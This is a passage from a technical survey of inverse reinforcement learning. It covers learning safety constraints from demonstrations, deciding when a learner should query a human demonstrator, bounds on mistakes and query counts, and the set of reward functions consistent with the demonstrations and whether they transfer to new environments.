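demonstrated policies, where N is the number of corners of the true safe set. The chance that the learner loses any return compared with the best safe policy is then at most δ, over the random draw of rewards. Four features, each with an upper and a lower limit, give a box with 16 corners. At δ = 0.05 the formula requires about 1,840 policies.

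The corresponding formula for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators is useless in practice because it requires more than 10¹⁸ policies with four features, γ = 0.9 and a rationality coefficient of 1. It shows that the learner eventually loses nothing, but not that this happens in a practical amount of time.

Each policy's feature expectations must also be estimated from trajectories. Lindner and colleagues' proof omits a square in a standard inequality. With the square restored, and costs between 0 and 1 per step, ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²) trajectories for each of the k policies are enough to keep all n expected costs within ε of their limits, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled trajectories. For four limits, 200 policies, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 485 trajectories per policy, while their formula gives 194.

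In experiments, CoCoRL needed far fewer policies than the theorem requires. Lindner and colleagues tested it in a driving simulator with a four-way intersection and limits on speeding, following too closely, collisions and leaving the road. With about 200 synthetic demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies with high returns, and every policy it found inside the hull was safe. When the optimiser found no policy in the hull, the car waited at the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward.

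The method also worked when the demonstrators had only turned left or right but the test required driving straight, and when the other cars drove more aggressively. Three versions of ordinary IRL usually avoided crashes but often broke the speed limit and drove too close to other cars.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner "simply replay previous expert behavior", which could work very poorly on a new task. How far this is true depends on the features. In Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds, the features recorded how often a policy took each action in each state, and CoCoRL did no better than picking the best demonstrated policy for each new reward, as long as the environment stayed the same. In the driving test, the features recorded only the four kinds of bad event, so a car could drive straight on even if no demonstrator had. Coarse features allow more new behaviour,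 but the guarantee fails if they omit something the real constraint depends on.

### A limit on the average or on every run

A policy counted as safe in the driving test even with collisions in up to 5% of steps, because the constraint was defined as a limit on expected cost. A robot limited to crossing the red tile 0.05 times per trip on average can cross it on one trip in twenty and stay within the limit, even if it falls on that trip. Kim and colleagues also allow negative costs, so safe steps can offset unsafe ones.

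Scobee and Sastry's constraints apply to every step of every run, since a forbidden action is unavailable. Whether a constraint should apply at every step or only on average depends on the harm. A limit on the average over many trips is reasonable for a few seconds of speeding, but not for falls down the stairs.

The two kinds of constraint coincide when the cost is never negative and the limit is zero, because an average of zero then means that the cost is zero on every run, apart from events of probability zero. If every demonstrator in CoCoRL's data has an expected collision count of exactly zero, so does every policy in the hull. It is hard to establish that the count is exactly zero, because a driver who crashes on 3% of trips still has about a 5% chance of making 100 trips in a row without a crash.

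### States from which failure is unavoidable

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) shows that a learner that infers constraints generally finds a backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable. This set is larger than the dangerous object itself. If a car is heading for a tree, the set includes the collision and also the moments before it when braking is already too late.

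The size of the tube depends on the vehicle. At 10 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, while a lorry that brakes at 2 needs 25. At that speed, the lorry's tube extends 15 metres further from the same wall than the car's.

Demonstrations cannot show whether the constraint forbids the whole tube or only the failure states. Any policy that enters the tube will fail, and the tube contains all the failure states, so a policy avoids failure exactly when it avoids the tube. Forbidding either set therefore allows the same policies, and a perfect demonstrator would behave identically under either constraint.

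Qadri and colleagues then prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' game recovers exactly the tube in a single round. In this version, the unconstrained learner visits every state and the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, so a perfect classifier identifies exactly the states in the tube. No real demonstrator visits every safe state, but demonstrations from many tasks together come closer to covering them all.

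They checked the theorem with a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations each for an agile and a sluggish version of the car. Both learned constraints resembled the tubes they computed numerically from the car's equations of motion. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. Many earlier experiments used agile systems, which may be why the difference had gone unnoticed.

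The result matters when someone transfers the constraint to another machine. A constraint learned from the lorry keeps the car needlessly far from the wall and may make its task impossible. The car's constraint is enough for the lorry if the lorry's planner looks far enough ahead to brake in time to stay out of the forbidden states. In Qadri and colleagues' analysis, transfer can therefore make a machine too cautious or its task impossible, but never makes it unsafe. This assumes that the learned constraint covers all the failure states and that the planner always respects it. A simpler controller that checks only its next step could drive the lorry to a point where it can no longer stop in time.

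CoCoRL's constraint does not have this problem in the same form, because the hull limits how much a vehicle speeds or collides. Those limits mean the same thing for any vehicle, though a different vehicle may be unable to meet them. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints on features of this kind. They also suggest collecting demonstrations from several machines and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

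### Learning without unsafe examples

Kim and colleagues' learner tries out policies while it is still working out the constraint, so on a real robot it could do the very things it is supposed to learn to avoid. Learning from recorded data removes that risk, but the main earlier method of this kind, ICSDICE, also needs recordings from policies that may break the constraint. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use safe demonstrations only. Their method has three parts:

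1. Fit a model of the environment's dynamics to the demonstrations.
2. Train a neural network to represent a constraint that the demonstrations satisfy and under which they look locally optimal. If the demonstrator could have earned more by changing an action slightly, something must have been holding them back.
3. Alter short stretches of the demonstrated actions at random and simulate the results in the learned model. Where the altered version earns more than the original, train the network to mark it as forbidden.

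The third part relies on a short proof. If the demonstrator was optimal, any altered stretch that earns more, counting the best safe return available afterwards, must break a constraint at one or more steps. Otherwise, the demonstrator could have followed it and continued safely for a higher total. In practice, both the dynamics and the later return are estimates, and the network learns to raise the average constraint value over the whole stretch, including any harmless steps.

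Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated mazes. They measured the overlap between the true and predicted forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, which was also given possibly unsafe data. A planner using the method's maps spent between 4% and 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with between 14% and 21% using ICSDICE's maps. Even a planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time there, because it clipped corners.

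On five simulated robots, the method reduced violations by between 35% and 97% compared with ICSDICE. For one walking robot, violating steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per thousand. The method used 50,000 recorded transitions from demonstrations, while ICSDICE had 200,000 more from other policies. No robot reached zero violations, although Zhang and colleagues define a constraint as something that must hold at every step. The method also assumes a known reward, and its simulated alternatives become less reliable as they move away from the demonstrations.

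SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), learns the value of each action directly instead of inferring the constraint. A classifier estimates how closely a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL replaces the task reward with a penalty and pushes the value of each action down towards that of a similar demonstrated state. This makes the robot less likely to choose an unfamiliar shortcut over known safe behaviour, but it can still learn to return to familiar states after straying.

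This design responds to a problem with *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on Scobee and Sastry's likelihood. That method judges a whole trajectory by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. If each of a hundred steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 37%, so a long trajectory can look dangerous even when no single step does.

Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks from people using a keyboard. The table gives the average safety cost per run, with the task reward in brackets. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints, and the unconstrained learner ignores safety. Each learner's results are averaged over three training runs.

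| Task | People | Unconstrained learner | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 (11.4) | 49.2 (27.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 34.2 (5.3) |
| Drive in a circle | 0 (24.3) | 392.2 (58.8) | 5.5 (26.3) | 29.3 (27.1) |
| Press buttons | 0 (14.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 70.1 (−3.8) |
| Push an object | 0 (7.5) | 245.4 (1.5) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 57.2 (−0.6) |

SafeQIL's safety cost was 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained learner's. VICRL had a lower safety cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but its reward collapsed on two of those three. People completed all four tasks with zero safety cost, and no learner came close to doing the same. SafeQIL learns by acting in the environment, so it incurs safety costs during training that the table does not include.

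### Is an unseen action a forbidden one?

One objection is that people leave most things undone for reasons unrelated to danger. They may not know about a shortcut, or they may prefer the carpet on the other route.

For CoCoRL, the objection affects only usefulness. Policies outside the hull may be safe, but the demonstrations cannot show that they are, so the learner stays inside and gives up any extra return those policies would have earned.

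Methods that know the reward can infer more, because the more attractive an action was, the more its absence suggests a constraint. At β = 1, one refusal of the short route made the constraint 21 times more likely relative to no constraint. By contrast, if a demonstrator would cross a tile on only one run in a thousand without a constraint, its absence from one run raises the likelihood of a constraint by just 0.1%. As with rewards, a less consistent demonstrator provides weaker evidence. At β = 0.1, one refusal of the short route multiplies the likelihood by only 2.3, although ten in a row multiply it by about 5,000.

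This answer works only if the assumed reward is right. If the demonstrators mildly preferred the long route because they liked its carpet, the method would wrongly infer from ten trips that the short route is forbidden. Demonstrations from people with different tastes would help, since someone who doesn't care about the carpet would eventually take the short route.

Missing a real ban is more dangerous than inferring a false one, which usually makes a robot less useful. An algorithm can miss a ban when no demonstrator had a reason to break it. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, but the goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. The algorithm therefore treated it as permitted. A robot with a goal in the upper left would have a reason to make the move, and the inferred bans would not prevent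 it.

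## Asking the demonstrator when the learner is unsure

Demonstrations don't show what the demonstrator would do in a situation they never faced. A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for that situation to come up. It can describe the situation, ask what the demonstrator would do, and hold off acting until its bound on the policy loss is low enough.

Asking one question can greatly reduce the robot's average loss. At the robot's fork, suppose again that the red tile has a penalty of 1 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. A robot that takes the short route without asking loses 1.6 on average. If it first asks a demonstrator with β = 1 which way to go, the demonstrator picks the short route about 86% of the time, which makes it almost certain that the penalty is 1. If the demonstrator picks the long route, the probability of the high penalty rises from 10% to 70%,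 and the robot takes the long route. Its mean loss falls to about 0.13. No setting of BROIL's λ could achieve this, because λ only changes how the robot acts given its existing uncertainty.

### Where to ask

Under most query rules, the learner scores every state and asks the demonstrator for the right action in the highest-scoring one. Several rules use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the formulas below, D stands for the demonstrations and answers so far.

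- **Policy entropy**, H(Π_s | D), which Lopes and colleagues proposed in 2009. Π_s is the list of probabilities with which the demonstrator takes each action in state s, and the score is high if the learner is unsure what they are.
- **Action entropy**, −Σ_a P(a | s, D) log P(a | s, D), which Kweon and colleagues used in 2023. The score is high if the learner cannot predict the demonstrator's next action.
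- **Value-at-risk of the loss**, VaR_α[V\*(s) − V^π(s) | D], where π is the learner's current policy. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule ActiveVaR.
- **Information gain about regret**, I(τ; E | s, D), where τ is the demonstrator's answer and E records which actions are better than the learner's own choices. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule PAC-EIG.

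Suppose the robot currently takes the short route at the fork but could also ask about two other places. In a jail cell, both available actions leave it where it is. At a doorway, going forward is better than turning back by either 1 or 3, with equal probability. At β = 1 the scores are:

| Rule | Fork | Jail cell | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0 | **1** |
| Action entropy (bits) | 0.59 | **1** | 0.63 |
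| 0.95-VaR of the loss | **16** | 0 | 0 |
| Information about regret (bits) | **0.34** | 0 | 0 |

The robot should ask only about the fork, because all actions are equally good in the jail cell and the robot already knows the better action at the doorway. If it chooses questions by policy entropy, it asks about the doorway, because it doesn't know how strongly the demonstrator prefers to go forward. With action entropy, it asks about the jail cell, where the demonstrator is equally likely to take any action. The answer doesn't change the posterior, so the jail cell keeps the highest score and the robot asks about it forever.

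Bajgar and colleagues produced this failure on a 6×6 grid with a jail state in one corner and three types of terrain with unknown penalties. The learner that chose its queries by action entropy requested every demonstration from the jail state and learned nothing useful. Two rules based on information gain, one about regret and one about the reward, led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

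Their example against policy entropy is less decisive. In one state the best action leads by either 4 or 6, and at β = 2 the demonstrator takes it more than 99.9% of the time in both cases. The exact policy entropy is still a full bit. However, Lopes and colleagues' method first sorts the probabilities into buckets, and with ten buckets both fall into the top one, so the score is 0. The problem returns with a noisier demonstrator, because at β = 0.25 the probabilities are 73% and 82%, which fall into different buckets.

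ActiveVaR can also pick the wrong question, because the loss it assigns to a state includes losses that happen later. Suppose the robot makes two choices in a row. At the first choice, one action gains 2 and the other loses 2, and at the second the amounts are 10, but the robot doesn't know which action is which. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible loss is 22 from the first choice onwards and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the robot is equally likely to start at either choice, that answer lowers its mean loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about the second choice would have lowered it to 1.

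PAC-EIG avoids this by considering each decision separately. It also compares individual actions, and Bajgar and colleagues give an example that shows why. A safe action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. A learner that maximises expected return takes the safe action, knowing that it is worth 50 less than the best one. It already knows its total regret, so if it asked the demonstrator only to learn about total regret, it would never ask.

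### What the tests of ActiveVaR found

After each answer, ActiveVaR samples the posterior again, finds the best policy for the most probable reward function, and recomputes the VaR of that policy's loss from every possible starting state. It stops when the highest of these values is below a threshold.

On a grid with barriers, Brown and colleagues found that a learner asking about random states needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring its worst loss below 0.01 as one that chose which states to ask about. Choosing the states helped only a little on another grid, where every cell had 48 features and nearly any question was informative.

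ActiveVaR can also use criticism from a person, who watches the robot act out its policy from the riskiest state and marks the good and bad parts. The person only has to recognise good behaviour. An earlier method that chose trajectories by information gain learned more from each criticism, but took about 866 seconds to choose each trajectory, compared with a hundredth of a second for ActiveVaR.

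### A guarantee that the questions will end

A three-step proof shows that, with PAC-EIG, the learner eventually reaches a PAC target, meaning a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For E, the learner sorts the alternatives to its own action in each state into three classes: no better, better by less than (1−γ)ε, and better by at least that much.

1. **If the target is not met, some state probably contains a serious mistake.** A policy that lost less than (1−γ)ε at every decision would lose less than ε in total, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Every reward function under which the policy loses ε or more must therefore put a mistake of at least (1−γ)ε in some state. These reward functions have a combined posterior probability above δ, so at least one of the |S| states contains such a mistake with probability δ/|S| or more.
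2. **Asking about that state is informative.** While it is learning, the learner takes the action most likely to be best, so it is right in that state with probability at least 1/|A|. It may therefore be right or badly wrong, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator acts differently in the two cases. If a better action leads by (1−γ)ε, the demonstrator takes it at least exp(β(1−γ)ε) times as often as the learner's action. The expected information gain is at least δ(1−e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A|−1)³|S|).
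3. **The learner can only gain a limited amount of information.** The initial entropy of E, called h, is at most |S||A|(|A|−1) ln 3. Dividing h by the smallest gain per query limits the expected number of queries to

4h|A|²(|A|−1)³|S| / (δ(1−e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

For a 10×10 grid with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives an upper bound of about 9.1 trillion queries. In Bajgar and colleagues' experiment with these settings, the learner reached the target within about 50 queries. The learner used a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the policy visits often, which the theorem does not cover. Plain PAC-EIG did about as well as ActiveVaR in that test, where the robot had only two possible starting states. When the robot could start anywhere on an 8×8 grid, ActiveVaR roughly matched the variant too.

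The formula is too loose for planning how many queries to make. Even if the demonstrator were perfect, so that a hundred answers, one per state, would reveal an optimal policy, the formula would still allow 14 billion. It is useful because it rules out failures like the jail cell, since some question is always informative until the learner reaches the target. It also shows that the number of queries need not grow exponentially with the number of states.

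As with the VaR bound, the probability in the target is over the posterior, so it is only as reliable as the prior and β. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the transition function; otherwise, the learner would have to explore as well as ask the demonstrator.

Bajgar and colleagues prove the first such guarantee for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators and general rewards. They describe it as the first for noisy demonstrators, but Melo and Lopes, in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a bound for a simpler kind of noise. Melo and Lopes's learner starts with a finite list of N candidate policies, each with one best action per state. After t queries, the probability that it picks the wrong candidate is at most N(1−λ)ᵗ, where λ depends on how noisy the answers are and how well the questions separate the candidates. With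 1,000 candidates and λ = 0.1, 94 queries bring this probability down to at most 5%, and doubling the number of candidates adds about seven queries.

That bound holds only if the candidates are related so that the learner can infer something about other states from an answer in one. Melo and Lopes point out that if every policy is possible, the learner has to sample every state sufficiently and gains almost nothing by choosing its questions. How much it gains therefore depends on assumptions about the reward, such as that it is a function of a few features.

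### When to stop asking

ActiveVaR's threshold is in units of reward, which are hard for a user to interpret. Trinh and colleagues' rescaled loss is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show how much reward is lost. On their scale, choosing at random scores 1. At the fork, choosing at random loses half as much on average as always taking the wrong route, so the wrong route scores 2 whether the loss is 3 extra steps or the equivalent of 16.

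In simulated grid and driving tasks, Trinh and colleagues compared their VaR test with two simpler stopping rules. The first stopped when the learned policy correctly predicted a held-out set of demonstrations, and the VaR test needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than this rule. The second stopped when the policy had not changed for several demonstrations. It stopped slightly earlier than the VaR test on these tasks but was much less accurate, because a policy can also stay the same when the demonstrations repeat the same information. Letting the robot choose its questions with ActiveVaR reduced the number of states it needed to see by a further 13%.

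A second test suits a robot that already has a working policy. The robot stops when it is confident that the new policy improves on the old one by a chosen percentage. With a target of 20%, this test made almost no errors in simulation. But Trinh and colleagues calculate the improvement by dividing the difference in return by the old return, which gives the wrong sign when that is negative. At the fork, moving from a return of −6 to −3 counts as an improvement of −50%. Dividing by the absolute value of the old return would fix this.

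A learner that recomputes its bound after every answer may also stop too early because of one lucky batch of reward samples. It can guard against this by checking the final bound on a fresh batch, as it can when comparing many policies.

### How few demonstrations could be enough

In Trinh and colleagues' user study, participants satisfied the VaR test with over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, who picked states at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose more informative examples. An ideal teacher, who knows the true reward and picks the best possible examples, shows how much the choice of examples could reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

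If the demonstrator is optimal, each demonstrated choice is an inequality. Choosing action a over action b in state s means that

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the feature expectations from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The weights that satisfy an inequality of this kind form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin.

The demonstrator's choice of the long route at the fork implies that the red tile's penalty c is at least 4. If the same demonstrator crosses a red tile where avoiding it would take six extra steps, c is also at most 6. Seeing the demonstrator avoid the tile when the detour takes two or three extra steps would not narrow this range.

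Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to select demonstrations:

1. Find the optimal policy for the true reward and list every half-space it implies.
2. Remove the half-spaces that already follow from the others.
3. For each possible demonstration, note which of the remaining half-spaces it reveals.
4. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that reveals the most new ones, until none are left.

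The task is to cover a list of items with as few sets as possible, which is known as the set cover problem. The greedy choice in step 4 may not find the smallest number of sets. Brown and Niekum state a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but that figure normally describes the share of items covered by a fixed number of sets. The standard result for covering every item is that the greedy method needs at most about 1 + ln n times the minimum number of sets, where n is the number of half-spaces. For behavioural cloning, *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that finding the smallest teaching set for a linear learner is NP-hard.

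On 9×9 grids with eight features, the method chose about 17 state–action pairs on average, in under a second. A learner given these pairs took a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. An earlier method, which chose demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible weights as much as possible, stopped after about eight pairs, and the learner was still wrong in 19% of states. That volume can be zero while very different reward functions remain possible, because the weights must lie on a flat surface if the demonstrator takes two equally good actions in the same state.

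A real learner doesn't know the optimal policy, so it can't use this method to choose questions. Brown and Niekum used it as a benchmark. On 100 random 10×10 grids, ActiveVaR came close to the ideal teacher, while policy entropy ended up no better than random questions.

They also built a learner that assumes it has a good teacher. It favours reward functions for which the given demonstrations would be a good teaching set, so it learns from what the teacher left out. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL. The assumption could mislead the learner when a person is just doing the task, because it would treat omissions as deliberate when they are not.

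### How many mistakes before the robot knows enough

A robot that works while it learns can make mistakes between questions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) limits the number of these mistakes. The robot does a sequence of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own known reward, such as points for parking the car, and the person's unknown general preferences, such as courtesy to other drivers, apply to all of them. The robot proposes a policy for each task. If the policy's loss is above ε, the attempt counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

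The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains the true preferences:

1. Plan for each task as if the preferences at the centre of the ellipsoid were the true ones.
2. After a mistake, compare the two policies. The demonstrated one is better under the true preferences but not under those at the centre, so the true preferences must lie on one particular side of a cut through the centre.
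3. Discard the other half and fit the smallest possible ellipsoid around what remains.

With d unknown preferences, each mistake divides the volume by at least exp(1/(2(d+1))). The cuts never remove preferences within ε/2 of the true ones, so the volume can't shrink forever. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most

2d(d+1) ln(4√d / ε)

For nine states, d is 8 because one state serves as the zero point. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 680 mistakes, regardless of the number or order of tasks. Amin and colleagues also prove that the number of mistakes any algorithm makes in the worst case grows at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε).

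A robot that can design its own tasks learns much faster. It can offer a known bonus for staying in each state instead of moving to a reference state, see which the person chooses, and raise or lower the bonus accordingly, in a binary search for every state's reward at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, but each demonstration must show the person's choice in every state.

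The mistake bound limits how often the robot goes wrong but not how badly. If the person reviews each policy before the robot acts, a mistake only takes up their time. In a more realistic version, the robot acts first and the person steps in when an action is worse than the best one by more than ε. Single demonstrations are noisy, so the robot collects a batch of mistakes before it updates its ellipsoid. With eight states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each batch contains 33 mistakes, which might be acceptable if the robot is parking rudely but not if it is falling down stairs.

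The person must also notice each mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that a suboptimal policy should not count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but not for damage that only becomes visible later, such as a slow leak behind a wall.

### Acting only when the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, try to prevent the harmful action itself. Their learner infers no reward. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator's behaviour and decides at every step whether to act or hand over control:

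1. Rank the models by posterior probability. Keep each model whose probability is at least η times the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it, where η is a small cut-off.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator choose.

At the fork with β = 1, a model with a red-tile penalty of 1 gives the short route a probability of 95%, and a model with a penalty of 20 gives it a probability of almost 0. If the learner keeps both models, the lowest probability that either one gives is about 0 for the short route and 5% for the long route. The robot therefore takes the long route without asking 5% of the time and asks the other 95%. Once the answers have eliminated one model, the robot copies the other and stops asking.

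Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − η/w, the true model is never eliminated. They also prove that the expected sum of the cubed query probabilities over all time is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/η³. The robot may keep asking questions forever, but they must become rarer. These results don't require the environment to reset, whereas earlier theory assumed that a robot could start again after a crash.

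By the main theorem, an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in control is also unlikely with the learner in control. However, the bound on the learner's probability of causing the event is very weak. For a single step with two actions, w = 0.1 and η = 0.01, it drops below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻³⁴⁶.

A simpler calculation gives a better bound for short runs. While the true model is still in the set, the learner's own probability of taking an action is never higher than the demonstrator's, and asking adds at most the demonstrator's probability again. An action is therefore at most twice as likely as under the demonstrator, and an event within t steps is at most 2ᵗ times as likely. Anything the demonstrator would never do still has probability zero. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing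 an accident within ten steps, the learner's chance is at most about one in a thousand. The theorem's bound grows roughly with t², so it is better than this one for long runs.

In a toy test, the learner recommended restaurants to a travel agency's three demanding clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million models. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

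All these results require the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The user also has to choose η well below w without knowing w. Because the learner only imitates, it copies the demonstrator's mistakes, including taking the wrong route on 5% of trips.

### Slow, unreliable and late answers

One objection to asking the demonstrator is that people take time to answer, contradict themselves and may not be paying attention when the robot needs an answer.

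Slow answers are the easiest problem to handle if the robot asks before it starts work. ActiveVaR and PAC-EIG can ask about any state in a simulator, so a delay causes no harm. The robot may even take longer than the person. On the 10×10 grid, Bajgar and colleagues needed about five minutes of computation per question, or over 12 hours for 150 questions. They also suggest asking for whole trajectories, since it is more natural to drive for a while than to label unrelated snapshots. For questions during operation, Cohen and colleagues describe a method by Hoque and colleagues that keeps asking until the estimated error falls well below the level that triggered the first question. The person answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

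Inconsistent answers do less damage if the inconsistency is random and the learner has roughly the right β, because it can ask again. Other inconsistencies are harder to model. Melo and Lopes cite studies in which people rewarded a robot for what they wanted it to do next instead of what it had just done. A learner that treats such rewards as feedback on its last action will draw the wrong conclusion, and asking again won't help.

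Late answers are the most serious problem for a robot that hands over control while moving. Cohen and colleagues' theorems assume that the demonstrator acts immediately whenever the learner asks. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop and its driver takes two seconds to respond, it has to ask at least 30 metres before the obstacle. If it notices its uncertainty later than that, it should brake without waiting for an answer.

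## Recovering every reward that fits the demonstrations

After a learner has used all its queries, many reward functions usually still fit the demonstrations. Most IRL algorithms pick one of them by a fixed rule, such as maximum entropy or the largest margin. A user who later moves a robot to another building can't tell which parts of its reward came from the demonstrations and which from the rule.

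Some researchers therefore return the whole feasible reward set and postpone choosing among its rewards. A user can then plan for the average reward in the set, or for the worst one, as *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* does. The basic definition of the set assumes that the demonstrator is exactly optimal.

### Two rooms and a door

Suppose a robot is either in the hall or in the study. In each room it can stay or push the door to move to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator pushes the door in the hall, then stays in the study forever. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each action in each room.

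Ng and Russell's condition is that no action may have a higher value than the demonstrated one. The demonstrator's return is 10·r(study, stay) from the study and r(hall, push) + 9·r(study, stay) from the hall, so the condition becomes two inequalities:

r(hall, stay) ≤ 0.1·r(hall, push) + 0.9·r(study, stay)

r(study, push) ≤ 1.9·r(study, stay) − 0.9·r(hall, push)

Any four numbers that satisfy both inequalities are in the feasible reward set. This form is convenient for checking a given reward. To generate rewards, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derived a second form:

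r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) − ζ(s, a)

V(s) is the demonstrator's expected return from state s, and it can be any number. ζ(s, a) is how much expected return they would lose by taking action a once in state s and then going back to their usual policy. It is zero for the demonstrated action and can be any non-negative number for the others. The feasible rewards are exactly those given by some such choice of V and ζ.

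Here are two members of the set. In the second, each push costs 5, perhaps because someone may be standing behind the door.

| | Harmless push | Costly push |
|---|---|---|
| r(hall, push) | 0 | −5 |
| r(hall, stay) | 0 | 0 |
| r(study, stay) | 1 | 1 |
| r(study, push) | 0 | 0 |
| V(hall), V(study) | 9, 10 | 4, 10 |
| ζ(hall, stay), ζ(study, push) | 0.9, 1.9 | 0.4, 6.4 |

The demonstrator's policy is optimal under both, so in this building it doesn't matter which one the learner plans with.

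### When the door sticks

In a second building the door sticks from the hall side, and a push opens it only one time in ten. Let c be the cost of a push. The return of a robot that keeps pushing until it gets through satisfies

V = −c + 0.9·(0.1 × 10 + 0.9·V), which gives V = (0.9 − c) / 0.19

If pushing is harmless, this return is about 4.7. If each push carries a penalty of 5, it is about −21.6. A robot that stays in the hall gets 0 either way. The two rewards therefore lead to opposite policies, and a robot that plans as if pushing were harmless loses about 21.6 if the penalty is real.

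With the other three rewards fixed, the original demonstration shows only that the penalty for a push is at most 9. In the second building, pushing is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than 0.9. More demonstrations in the first building would not help, because each would show the same push.

Metelli and colleagues rule out this problem by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one, which is not true in the sticking door example. Their transfer guarantee depends on this assumption. They consider it unavoidable in their setting because watching an optimal demonstrator reveals which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

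Changing only the discount factor can cause the same problem. With a working door, pushing is worthwhile if c is at most γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and about 8.5 at γ = 0.895. A demonstrator with c = 8.8 would push in the first case and stay in the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of demonstrator models, a reward learned under one transition function may have the wrong optimal policies under another. The same is true of a new discount factor for many of these models, even if it is very close to the original, unless the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

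Transfer can still work in particular cases. Metelli and colleagues tested it on a 3×3 grid with a central obstacle that pushed the robot back 80% of the time. In grids where the obstacle pushed back less often, a cloned policy did worse the more the grid differed from the original, while a reward from the feasible set led to an optimal policy. They chose that reward by maximising the gap between the demonstrated actions and the others, so the result supports that selection rule on that grid but doesn't show that every reward in the set would transfer.

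### Watching the same demonstrator twice

Identifiability concerns what a learner could find out about the reward from unlimited data. If the demonstrator is optimal, the learner can recover only the feasible set. A demonstrator who sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, provided the learner knows how those mistakes depend on the reward.

The usual assumption is an entropy-regularised demonstrator, who maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability and so behaves much like a Boltzmann-rational one. For this demonstrator, the second form of the feasible set becomes

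r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) + (1/β) log P(a | s)

where V now includes the bonus. The frequency of each action determines the last term, which replaces the unknown ζ. Only V remains free, with one number per state.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that watching such a demonstrator pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. The two rooms show why. Take two rewards that both explain the behaviour with a working door. Their difference must have the form V(s) − 0.9·ΣT·V, with some numbers h for the hall and k for the study. If both rewards also explain the behaviour with the sticking door, the same difference must fit those transitions too, with numbers h′ and k′:

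| | Working door | Sticking door |
|---|---|---|
| hall, stay | 0.1h | 0.1h′ |
| study, stay | 0.1k | 0.1k′ |
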